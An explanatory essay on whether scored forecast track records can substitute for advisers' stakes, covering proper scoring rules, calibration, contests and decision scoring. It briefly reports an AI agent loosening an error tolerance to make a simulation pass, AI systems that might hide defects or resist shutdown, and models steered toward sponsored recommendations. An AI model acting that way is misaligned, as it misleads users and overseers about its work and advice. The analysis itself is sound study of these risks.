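# Scored track records as a substitute for adviser stakes

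## What does an adviser's stake do, and which parts could a score do instead?

An adviser is a person or system whose forecast or recommendation someone else acts on. Doctors, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts are advisers, and so is a chatbot when someone asks it which laptop to buy. People usually ask because they know less than the adviser does, and for the same reason they have trouble judging the answer. One old way around this difficulty is to look at the adviser's stake, which is anything the adviser stands to lose if the advice turns out badly, such as money, a licence or a legal claim. Liability is one such stake, a legal duty to pay for harm that one's advice or product caused.

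Another way is to look at how the adviser's earlier advice turned out. A scored track record is a complete list of an adviser's past forecasts or recommendations, each scored against the outcome using a rule fixed beforehand. The list has to be complete so that the adviser can't show only the successes. The rule is fixed beforehand because people could otherwise argue later about what counted as a success.

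Suppose a pump maker needs a new supplier of castings and asks an adviser which of three foundries to sign. The adviser names one and gives it an 85% chance of delivering the first order on time. The firm can't check the recommendation or the probability before signing. If the adviser is a human consultant, the firm may be reassured because the consultant could lose clients or face a lawsuit. Could a list of the consultant's last two hundred forecasts, with every late delivery marked, reassure the firm as much if the consultant lost nothing when a foundry was late?

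How much of an adviser's stake a score could replace depends on what the stake did for the firm. A stake serves at least four purposes: it deters careless or dishonest advice, keeps bad advisers out of the trade, helps the listener judge how far to rely on the advice, and, if the stake is liability, compensates people harmed by bad advice. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, found a similar range of purposes when they surveyed research on accountability in law, medicine, public administration and other fields. They also found little agreement on what accountability means. One review they cite counted 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone.

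### The case for stakes

*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) makes the best-known modern argument for stakes, which is that anyone whose actions might harm others should be exposed to some of the damage. Its main example is Hammurabi's code, about 3,800 years old, which put a builder to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. A builder knows more about the foundations than any inspector, and foundations are the best place to hide cheap work. The penalty gives the builder a reason to get them right even if an inspector would miss the fault.

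Besides deterring bad advice, the rule removes bad advisers. Bad drivers share the risks of the road and are sooner or later removed by them. Similarly, an unskilled forecaster who bets personal money goes broke. The rule screens out honest but incompetent advisers as well as dishonest ones, even if no client ever reads a track record. Taleb and Sandis derive a bargain from this that needs no regulator: "I will listen to your forecast if you are exposed to losses".

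They also have a direct argument against judging people on past performance alone. Suppose an operator collects a share γ of the gains in every good period and keeps the job until the first bad one. Let F be the probability that a period is good, and E the average gain when it is. The operator's expected income is then roughly

γ × E × F / (1 − F).

The last part, F / (1 − F), is the expected number of good periods before the first bad one. It is 9 when F is 0.9 and 99 when F is 0.99. The formula leaves out the size of the loss in the bad period, so the operator gains by replacing frequent small losses with a rare, enormous one, even if clients end up poorer on average. If clients judge a consultant by the share of on-time deliveries, the consultant has the same reason to favour a foundry that is punctual for years and then goes bankrupt with its customers' deposits. People disagree about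 how much a longer or better record could help with such rare disasters.

Taleb and Sandis conclude that no method of managing risk can replace skin in the game where one party knows more and keeps the gains while others bear the losses. But they count reputation as a stake whenever a mistake lowers future earnings, as it does for a surgeon whose errors are visible. By their definition, a public record that drives clients away from a poor forecaster is already skin in the game. Their concern is with cases where reputation fails, because the gains are too large or because nobody can trace the harm to its source.

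### The case for keeping score

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent decades running forecasting tournaments, in which people put probabilities on well-defined events and a neutral umpire scores them. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) compares Tom Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist who has often visited the Oval Office, with Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska. Flack gave probabilities on hundreds of questions over four years in a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored. He did well enough to become a superforecaster, a person picked out by a long record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts. Flack's accuracy is on record, but nobody knows how accurate Friedman is.

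Friedman surely has more reputation to lose than Flack, but like most pundits, he writes in his columns that things "could" or "might" happen. People take such words to mean a probability of anything from about 10% to about 85%, so no outcome can clearly count against the forecast, and his reputation is never really at risk. Tetlock describes this as appearing to go out on a limb without actually doing so. When he and the journalist Dan Gardner invited prominent pundits to enter a tournament, more than 90% turned them down. A stake works only if something can trigger the loss, and in many trades only a score could do that.

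Tetlock's second complaint is that the stakes advisers do face often change which errors they make without making them more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe an "accountability ping-pong" in which critics blamed US agencies first for missing the September 11 attacks and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An analyst who has to sort unstable regimes from stable ones on ambiguous evidence will make some errors, and can only choose which kind. Blame for a missed warning lowers the analyst's threshold for the next warning, and blame for a false alarm raises it again, but neither makes the analyst better at telling the regimes apart. Tetlock and Mellers would replace the blame with accuracy measures that both political parties accept in advance, though they concede that nobody knows how much accuracy this would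 gain.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) want rival experts to make "reputational bets" on their theories, and they suggest that reputational penalties may explain why their forecasters showed so little overconfidence. If so, a track record works in a tournament partly because a bad score hurts the forecaster's reputation. A human adviser's score almost always carries this penalty along with its information, so it is hard to tell what the information could do by itself.

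### What the score could do alone

Most directly, a score shows the listener how far to rely on the advice. A stake does this too, but indirectly. Suppose the consultant charges the pump maker $10,000 and promises to pay back $50,000 if the foundry is late. Ignoring the consultant's time and any dislike of risk, the deal is worth taking only if the chance of a late delivery is below 10,000/50,000, or one in five. A consultant who accepts therefore believes the foundry is at least 80% likely to be on time. That is useful to know, but the firm still can't tell whether this consultant's beliefs about foundries are any good.

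An adviser can have a real stake and give sincere advice that is still poor. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) examined the accounts of more than 4,000 Canadian advisers and almost 500,000 of their clients between 1999 and 2013. Most of these advisers personally bought the kind of expensive, actively managed funds that advisers are usually suspected of pushing to earn commissions. They also chased recent winners, just as their clients did, and kept doing both after they left the industry. Advisers and clients alike fell about 3% a year short of a comparable benchmark after fees. These advisers would pass Taleb and Sandis's test of asking what the forecaster personally holds, but a running comparison with a cheap index fund would have shown that their advice was poor.

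Screening is harder to do with a score, because somebody has to read the score and act on it. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, called for running tallies of forecasters' accuracy. In a reply, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that audiences wanted such tallies. He had tried to sell firms on internal betting markets to forecast sales and completion dates. The firms mostly accepted that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but still were not interested. A reporter had also told him that a large Washington media firm dropped a project to collect pundits' records, supposedly because readers did not care. In Hanson's view, track records will not discipline forecasters until listeners think less of those with bad records.

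Advisers' stakes are imperfect too, and a score should be compared with stakes as they work in practice. Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, followed about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. After misconduct such as misrepresentation or unauthorised trading, roughly half of the advisers left their jobs within a year, so they did have something to lose. But roughly half of those who lost a job found another in the industry within a year, often at firms with more misconduct of their own. Past offenders were five times as likely to offend as comparable colleagues. Advisers' misconduct records were on a public website, but many customers did not know that the website existed or how to read it. The site lists complaints and disciplinary events, which is much less than a scored track record, but it supports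 Hanson's doubt by showing that advisers on a public list can keep finding clients when customers don't read it.

How well a score deters careless advice depends on the adviser. A consultant who hopes for more work from the pump maker, or from anyone who might see the list, has a reason to take care over the 85%. A consultant who retires next month has no such reason, but could still be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. Liability has a drawback that a score may avoid, though, because fear of a claim can distort advice as well as improve it. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared active-duty soldiers treated in US military hospitals, who cannot sue, with other patients, who can. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from suits lowers spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the extra care given to patients who can sue therefore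 seems to have protected the doctor. A consultant worried about a lawsuit might likewise steer the pump maker to the most expensive and best-known foundry. Under a well-designed scoring rule, by contrast, advisers get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Compensation is the only job a score cannot do at all. If the castings arrive six weeks late and the assembly line stops, a mark against the consultant's name does not cover the wages. Many stakes don't compensate the client either, including a lost licence and the death of Hammurabi's builder. Liability does, because the money goes to the injured party. In the cases Matvos and Seru studied, the median settlement was $40,000 and the mean $550,000.

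### Advisers with nothing to lose

If the pump maker asks an AI system instead of the consultant, the adviser has no fee, licence or career at stake. But the system could build a much larger track record, because it can answer thousands of old supplier questions in an afternoon, while the consultant would need a working life to answer a few hundred.

Nathan DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for the fact that consequences fall on the people and institutions around an AI system and never on the component that chose the action (*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, 2026). One example is an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening an error tolerance, which would hide the problem the scientists need to see. A human operator who did this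 would know they might be held responsible later. Engineers may retrain or restrict the AI afterwards, but fear of that played no part in its choice. Liability affects the choice only through the organisation, which has its own reasons to install checks. DeBardeleben points out that who is held liable after a failure is a different question from what prevents the bad action beforehand.

DeBardeleben accepts that a future system could care about its reputation but does not welcome the possibility, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival would also have a reason to hide its defects or resist shutdown.

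His argument is about systems that act, and he allows that the difference may be negligible for one that only summarises logs. If an AI only recommends a foundry, a purchasing manager still makes the decision and could lose their job over it. That helps only a little, because the stake then falls on the person who knows least. The manager asked the AI because they couldn't tell which foundry was reliable.

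Developers can also fill part of the gap by training a system on the score. Training shapes the advice before the system gives it, as fear of consequences does in a person. DeBardeleben would call this engineering feedback, not accountability, and that seems right for questions of blame. The distinction matters less to the pump maker, which needs the 85% figure to be given carefully and honestly. It has little reason to mind whether fear or training produced that care and honesty, provided the training didn't just teach the system a trick for scoring well.

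Having nothing to lose can also be an advantage in an adviser. Much of the trouble with human advice comes from advisers protecting their own interests. A doctor orders one more test to guard against blame, an analyst avoids repeating the last embarrassing error, and a pundit says "might" to avoid being proved wrong. A system without a career or a fee lacks those particular motives.

The operator of an AI adviser may have its own motives, however. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and within six weeks was reportedly earning money from them at a rate of about $100 million a year. The same paper describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when their instructions gently nudged them to. Users can add counter-instructions of their own. The most effective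 of four short ones reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two from OpenAI. But a user has to suspect the nudge first, and people seem inclined to trust. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, and rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and more sycophantic. Their actual donations did not differ, so the ratings may overstate how far people would follow such advice with money at stake.

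A score on an adviser's probabilities would expose a sponsor's influence only if that influence changed the probabilities. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language more often for sponsored books than for other books, by 96 percentage points. The gap for outright false claims was only 3 points. If the pump maker's AI adviser inflated a paying foundry's chance of delivering on time from 70% to 85%, the foundry's late deliveries would worsen the adviser's score over time. If the adviser gave honest probabilities for all three foundries but wrote more warmly about one of them, its score would not reveal the favoritism.

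## What makes a score reward honest probabilities?

Suppose the consultant gives the foundry an 85% chance of delivering on time, and the castings arrive late. The forecast could still have been right, because someone who says 85% expects about three such orders in twenty to be late. One settled question (a forecast question whose outcome is known) can't show whether 85% was the right number, so a score is informative only over many questions. Whoever sets the scoring rule has to choose it carefully, because advisers adapt to it.

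The pump maker might, for example, award a point whenever the outcome the consultant called more likely happens. Forecasts of 51% and 99% would then earn the same point, so the consultant would have no reason to tell the firm which one to rely on.

Meteorologists had argued about such problems for more than half a century when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a solution. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that arbitrary scoring systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system". They often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. He wanted a system that gave forecasters no reason to say anything except what they thought, and saw that this was possible if they stated probabilities. Statisticians now call such a system a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, advisers get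 the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

### The Brier score

Let p be the probability the consultant reports for an on-time delivery, and let x be 1 if the delivery is on time and 0 if it is late. The Brier score is the squared gap between them, (p − x)², and lower is better. A forecast of 85% scores 0.0225 if the castings are on time and 0.7225 if they are late. (Brier added up the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, so his own figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

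To see why this rule is proper, suppose the consultant privately believes the chance is q and reports p. By the consultant's own lights, the score will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The consultant can't change q(1 − q), which depends only on the belief q. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when the report p equals q and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score.

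Squaring matters because a penalty equal to the distance between p and x can reward exaggeration. The expected penalty would be q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p. If q is above one half, the line slopes downwards, and the consultant does best by reporting 100%. The table shows the expected penalty for four reports by a consultant who believes the probability is 70%.

| Report | Brier score | Absolute error |
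|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Proper scores also measure what a forecast is worth to someone who acts on it sensibly, according to Wu (2025) in *Trustworthy AI*. Suppose the pump maker can buy a backup batch of castings, with its price expressed as a fraction of what a stopped assembly line would cost. The firm buys the backup whenever the forecast chance of a late delivery is higher than that fraction. If every price from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the firm's average cost is half the Brier score plus an amount that depends only on whether the delivery was late. A consultant with a lower Brier score therefore saves money for a firm that faces a wide range of such decisions, though perhaps not for a firm that always faces the same one.

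### The log score and other proper rules

The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened. The statistician I. J. Good suggested it in *Rational Decisions* (Good, reprinted 1992), a lecture from September 1951, to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. Higher scores are better, and zero is perfect. If the delivery is late, a consultant who gave an 85% chance of on-time delivery scores the natural logarithm of 0.15, or about −1.9. One who said 99% scores about −4.6, and one who said 100% scores minus infinity.

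In *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Carvalho (2015) gives a short proof that the logarithmic rule is proper too. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, the expected score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). The slope is zero at the maximum, so q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only when p = q.

The Brier and log scores differ most near 0 and 1. If a consultant believes a foundry has a 1% chance of going bankrupt but reports 0.1%, the Brier score gives the same expected penalty as for reporting 50.9% when the belief is 50%, because both reports are off by 0.9 percentage points. Under the log score, the expected penalty for understating the bankruptcy risk is more than 80 times the penalty for the error at 50%. This makes the log score attractive if the pump maker worries about rare disasters, but a single forecast of 100% that turns out wrong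 ruins a record permanently, because its penalty is infinite.

With more than two outcomes, the Brier score can also favour a forecaster who gave the actual result a lower probability. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, uses the example of an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives a Brazil win 50%, a draw 30% and a Brazil loss 20%. A second gives them 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins, and the first forecaster gets the better Brier score because the score also depends on how the remaining probability was spread between the other two outcomes. The log score depends only on the probability given to the actual result, so it ranks the second forecaster higher.

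There are infinitely many other proper rules. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 how to generate them, and Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 review covers the theory in full. The method starts with any smooth curve that bends upwards between 0 and 1. The height of the curve at q is the expected score (higher is better) of an adviser who believes q and reports it. An adviser who believes q but reports p expects a score equal to the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. Because the curve bends upwards, that line lies below it everywhere except at p, so reporting anything but q lowers the adviser's expected score. The curve q² − q produces the Brier score with its sign reversed.

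The choice of curve determines where in the probability range dishonesty is penalized most, but any of these rules would satisfy Brier's requirement. The Brier score remains popular partly because it is easy to split into components.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the consultant's record covers 200 foundry orders, of which 160, or 80%, arrived on time. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. The average Brier score then equals

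uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error.

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall share of on-time deliveries, so here it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the two. Discrimination is the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. It is measured by the squared gap between each group's on-time rate and the overall rate, averaged over all the forecasts.

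Three hypothetical consultants forecast whether each of the same 200 orders will arrive on time. The first gives 150 orders a 90% chance, and 135 of them arrive on time. The first gives the other 50 a 50% chance, and 25 of them arrive on time. The second gives every order an 80% chance. The third sorts the orders into the same two groups as the first, but gives them chances of 100% and 20%.

| Consultant | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
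|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% or 50% | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Always says 80% | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Says 100% or 20% | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The consultant who always quotes the base rate is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between foundries. The overconfident one has the same score but is much more useful, since a client who has seen the record can read "100%" as 90% and "20%" as 50%. Foster and Vohra (2011) make a similar point in *Calibration* with weather that alternates between dry and wet. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, but one who alternates between 10% and 90% is far more informative despite being miscalibrated. Calibration is also easier to fake than it looks, as a later section explains.

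Brier's own data showed overconfidence. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but it fell on only about half the occasions when the forecaster had given it a probability of 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

Raw Brier scores from different lists of questions shouldn't be compared, because the uncertainty term can differ between lists. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always quotes that rate scores 0.25. In a dry place where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who always quotes the local rate scores 0.09. A score of 0.15 would therefore show skill in the wet place but would be worse than quoting the local rate in the dry one. In the same way, a consultant who forecasts only for foundries known to be punctual will get an excellent Brier score.

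The usual remedy is to compare each adviser with a baseline, the score anyone could get without skill. Brier did this with ten rain forecasts that scored 0.095 on the scale used here. Forecasting 30% every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.21. But MacKay warns that dividing by a baseline also stretches or shrinks the differences due to skill, and can stop the score being proper if the baseline comes from the same outcomes. He concludes that scores from tournaments with different events can't be compared fairly, so two consultants would have to forecast the same orders for a fair comparison.

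### How strong is the incentive?

Propriety guarantees that honesty gives the best expected score, but it doesn't guarantee a large margin. Under the Brier score, a report that differs from the forecaster's true belief by 0.1 worsens the expected score by only 0.1², or 0.01. If the pump maker deducted $100 for each full point, the consultant could shade every forecast by ten percentage points and lose only an extra $1 per forecast on average.

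Effort has the same problem. The well-calibrated consultant in the table improved on the base rate by 0.03 per forecast, which would be worth $3. If telling good foundries from bad ones takes a day's visit, a consultant who cares only about the money will skip the visit and forecast 80%. Part of Wu's dissertation is about designing proper rules that reward effort as strongly as a limited budget allows.

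The proof also assumes that the adviser cares only about the expected score. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer a report nearer 50%, because it narrows the gap between the better and worse possible scores. At exactly 50%, the Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens. Savage knew about this, and called the assumption "presumably tolerable if only moderate sums of money are involved". Sums large enough to make honesty worth the trouble may therefore also be large enough for risk aversion to distort the reports. Carvalho shows that even a rule tailored to an adviser's attitude to money fails if the adviser also gives small probabilities too much weight, as many people do.

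Economists thought they had largely dealt with risk aversion by paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize. Because the only possible results are the prize or nothing, anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, however much they dislike risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people actually do.

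Experimenters told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a randomly chosen urn was red, such as 8 in 10, then asked them for the chance that it was red, so the students only had to repeat the number. A student who reported p as the chance of red won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − p)² if the urn was red and 1 − p² if it was blue. If the true chance was 80%, reporting 80% gave an 84% chance of winning, and reporting 70% gave 83%. Each group had about 60 students and played ten rounds. The experimenters told every student that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, but showed only some of them the numbers behind that advice.

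Students who saw the numbers gave false reports 41.5% of the time, against 21.7% for those who did not. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and the informed students' errors tended towards 50%. Only 15% of the informed students reported correctly in all ten rounds, compared with half of the uninformed students. One student explained that guessing 50% gave a 75% chance of winning the money whichever urn came up.

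The researchers then looked for the cause. Giving people a calculator that showed the overall chance of winning for each report lowered the rate of false reports to 32.5%, so poor arithmetic seems to be only part of the explanation. Another group started without the numbers but saw after each round what their reports had earned. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In a further test, 162 people chose directly among the payoffs, with no question about beliefs, and most didn't pick the option with the highest chance of winning. Many seem to have accepted a little less in the likely case to gain more in the unlikely one.

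Rounding does not fully explain the effect. The *BSR Online Appendix* to the experiment reports rates of 31.2% and 16.2% even when errors of up to five points are ignored. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in a *Replication Report* on the study and confirmed the pull towards the centre. But the prize-based rule may still be better than the older one it replaced. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found that earlier results favouring it over a plain quadratic payment also held in a new design.

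The experiment undermines the idea that a proof of propriety is enough to produce honest reports, but it doesn't show that scoring makes advisers dishonest. The students were playing for $8, so shading by ten points cost them an average of eight cents, and they had no reputation or client to think about. Still, a scored track record gives advisers the kind of feedback that made the students' reports worse. The pump maker might do better to tell its consultants plainly that honesty scores best and leave out the table of payoffs. When Danz and colleagues described the payment rule in words, without numbers, the rate of false reports was 24.5%, close to the rate with no explanation.

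### When a commission pays better

A consultant may also have something to gain from a false report. Suppose a foundry offers a commission c if the consultant overstates its chance of punctual delivery from 60% to 90%. The lie adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the consultant's expected Brier score. Let w be what the consultant loses, in money or anything worth money, for each point of Brier score. Honesty pays only if

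0.09 × w > c.

For a commission of $500, w would have to exceed about $5,600. If nothing depends on the score, w is zero and any commission outweighs it. A proper scoring rule can't overcome a conflict of interest by itself, because the incentive comes from what the adviser stands to lose by scoring badly. That may be future clients, a bonus or a good name, all of which are stakes in the sense of the previous section.

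Commissions often depend on how enthusiastic the adviser is, and then even a large w may not be enough to make the honest report the most profitable. If the consultant earns an extra k for each unit of probability added to the report, the most profitable report is q + k/(2w). With a commission of $10 per percentage point and w at $5,000, the consultant overstates by ten points. Doubling w halves the overstatement, but no finite w removes it.

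Late deliveries would eventually expose a consultant who lied often, as they would the sponsored AI adviser in the previous section. Rare lies are much harder to catch. Ten overstatements of 60% as 90% among 200 otherwise honest forecasts would raise the average score by only 0.0045, which could easily be mistaken for luck. A corrupt consultant would therefore do best to build an honest record and lie only on a few valuable occasions.

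If an AI adviser has nothing to gain or lose, c and w are both zero. The scoring rule then gives it no reason to be honest unless its developers have trained it on the score. A later section covers this kind of training.

### Contests that reward only the winner

Tying a larger bonus to the score encourages honest reports only if the bonus rises in proportion to the score. If the pump maker pays only consultants whose scores pass some threshold, or only the consultant with the top score, a consultant's best report is no longer the honest one.

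Suppose 101 consultants forecast the same ten orders, each of which has a 70% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others. A hundred of them honestly say 70% each time, and the last says 100%. That consultant has a much worse expected Brier score, 0.30 against 0.21, but comes first outright if no more than one order is late, which happens about 15% of the time. If that consultant also said 70%, all 101 would tie, and each would have less than a 1% chance of the prize if the organisers drew lots.

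*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) uses a mathematical model to show the same result for forecasters who only want to beat a rival, who should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. People in the lead are tempted to be more cautious instead. MacKay was ahead in his department's 2010 World Cup tournament with a few games left, and switched to more cautious probabilities than his own calculations supported. His new probabilities turned out to be almost identical to the bookmakers', which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along.

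MacKay suggests that organisers collect every forecast in advance, so that nobody can react to the standings. That would have stopped his own manoeuvre, but not the consultant who says 100% ten times, because that consultant doesn't need to know the standings. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), Witkowski and colleagues prove more generally that no contest that picks a single winner without any element of chance can make honesty the best policy for everyone. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning, so a worse forecaster sometimes takes the prize. They show that for one event and two forecasters, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honesty picks the more accurate forecaster more often.

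Clients create this kind of contest whenever they all hire the consultant at the top of a public ranking. Few firms would choose a consultant by lottery, but they could avoid rewarding exaggeration by dividing the work among several consultants, with shares that rise in proportion to their scores. They could also pay each consultant according to the gap between that consultant's score and the average of the others. Better forecasters would still earn more, and *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) shows that each consultant does best by reporting an honest probability, since none can change the others' scores.

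## How can a recommendation be scored when only one course is taken?

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of events that the forecast can't influence, such as tomorrow's rain. Recommendations are harder to score because clients act on them. If the pump maker signs one foundry on the consultant's advice, nobody learns how the others would have done. The consultant's probabilities are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities of an outcome given that some action or event takes place, and only the forecast for the chosen foundry can be checked against a result. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) attributes the failure of ordinary proper scoring rules here to the fact that the client can observe the results of only the one decision it makes.

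Suppose the pump maker has to choose between two suppliers. An order with supplier A earns the firm $100,000 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. An order with supplier B is certain to earn $10,000. The expected profit from A is $60,000, so a firm that can afford the risk should choose A. Only the consultant knows these figures.

A consultant judged by the Brier score would rather the firm chose B. An honest forecast of 60% for A has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because nobody can tell in advance which orders will succeed, while a forecast of 100% for B scores a perfect 0. To steer the firm to B, the consultant only has to say that A has a 5% chance. A then looks worth $5,000, so the firm signs B and never learns whether A would have succeeded. After two hundred such decisions, the consultant would have a perfect record, and the firm would have earned $2 million instead of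 the $12 million it could have expected from A.

A consultant who held 1% of the firm's profit would expect $600 from A and $100 from B, and would recommend A.

### Always taking the option that looks best

Other scoring rules share the Brier score's problem. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if a client always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both an honest forecast and the right choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats their example, which uses the log score. One option has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the other has 25%. If the adviser is honest, the client takes the better option and the adviser's expected score is −0.69. If the adviser says the better option has only a 20% chance, the client takes the other one. Its outcome is easier to predict, so the adviser's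 expected score improves to −0.56.

Betting markets can fail in the same way. Robin Hanson, the economist who tried to persuade firms to use internal markets, proposed "decision markets" in 1999. A firm would open one market for each option, take the option with the best price, and cancel the bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Market prices put the chance of making a profit at two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third.

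A trader in this market earns money by improving on the previous forecast. If the trader corrects only the solar price, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. But if the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for an accurate forecast about the worse investment.

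### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show that a client can restore honesty by giving every option some chance of being chosen, then dividing the adviser's score by the chosen option's chance. Suppose the pump maker takes the better-looking supplier 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. When it takes the second supplier, it multiplies the consultant's penalty by 20, so that supplier counts as much, on average, as if the firm had been certain to take it. The expected penalty is therefore the sum of the Brier scores for both suppliers, whatever the consultant says about either.

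An honest consultant now expects a total penalty of 0.24. One who falsely gives A a 5% chance expects (0.05 − 0.6)² more, for a total of about 0.54. Steering the firm to B no longer hides the lie, because the firm will still occasionally sign A, and the penalty will then be very large.

Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by picking a question at random and giving it more weight the less likely it was to be picked.

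The drawback is that the firm must sometimes take an option it believes is worse. Signing B 5% of the time costs the pump maker $2,500 per decision on average. It could lower the chance to 1% and the cost to $500, but it would then have to multiply some penalties by 100, and the consultant's score would depend almost entirely on one decision in a hundred. The consultant may also doubt that the firm would really choose the worse option, especially if that option is a supplier close to bankruptcy. Small probabilities are a problem in machine learning too. Hudson points out that a developer would need enormous amounts of training data for the rare choices to occur often enough.

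A client who wants honest forecasts for every option has to choose partly at random, whatever the scoring formula, because an adviser has no reason to be accurate about an option that the client will certainly reject.

### Why the right score is a share

The pump maker may not need a forecast for every supplier. It could ask the adviser to recommend one and forecast the resulting profit, then follow the recommendation. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which scores make it best for the adviser to recommend well and forecast honestly in this case. They found that every such score amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the client's project.

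To see why, suppose a third supplier, C, is certain to earn the firm $60,000. A firm that cares about expected profit is indifferent between A and C, so an honest consultant must expect the same score from recommending either. If C gave the consultant a better score, as it would under the Brier rule, the consultant would still recommend C if its profit fell slightly below $60,000, even though A would then be the better choice. An honest consultant's expected score can therefore depend only on the expected profit of the recommended option. Any extra reward for predicting something else, such as the chance of a six-week delay, would favour suppliers for which it was easy to predict.

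Suppose the consultant has reported an expected profit of $60,000. The score must have the same average whether the profit is a sure $60,000 or any gamble that averages $60,000, such as one between zero and $100,000. This is possible only if the score is a straight line in the actual profit. The line can't slope downwards, or the consultant would want the firm to do badly. A payment that rises in a straight line with a firm's profit is a share of the profit, plus or minus a fee.

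One rule of this kind is

score = 2my − m²,

where m is the profit the consultant predicts and y is the actual profit, both in units of $100,000, and higher scores are better. If the consultant truly expects a profit of μ, the expected score is μ² − (m − μ)². Honesty makes the second term zero, and recommending the most profitable supplier makes the first as large as possible. The expected score is 0.36 for an honest recommendation of A and 0.01 for B.

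The same score can be written as y² − (y − m)². The second term is the familiar squared error, which lowers an honest consultant's score by 0.24 on average for A and by nothing for B. The first term is a bonus for profit. It averages 0.60 for A and 0.01 for B, so it more than offsets the penalty for A's unpredictability.

A consultant who predicts m is in effect buying 2m shares in the order for a total price of m². Each extra share costs more than the last, so the consultant buys until the next share would cost as much as the consultant expects it to pay. The number of shares bought therefore reveals the profit the consultant expects. Someone who recommends A buys 1.2 shares for 0.36, and loses the whole 0.36 if the order fails.

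The theorem implies that if an adviser wants a high score and the client follows the advice, a score that rewards good recommendations must make the adviser gain and lose with the client. The pump maker could keep the score in points instead of dollars, but the points would still have to rise and fall with its profit, and they would influence only a consultant who cared about points. An accuracy record can measure a forecaster well and still give the forecaster a reason to recommend the wrong supplier.

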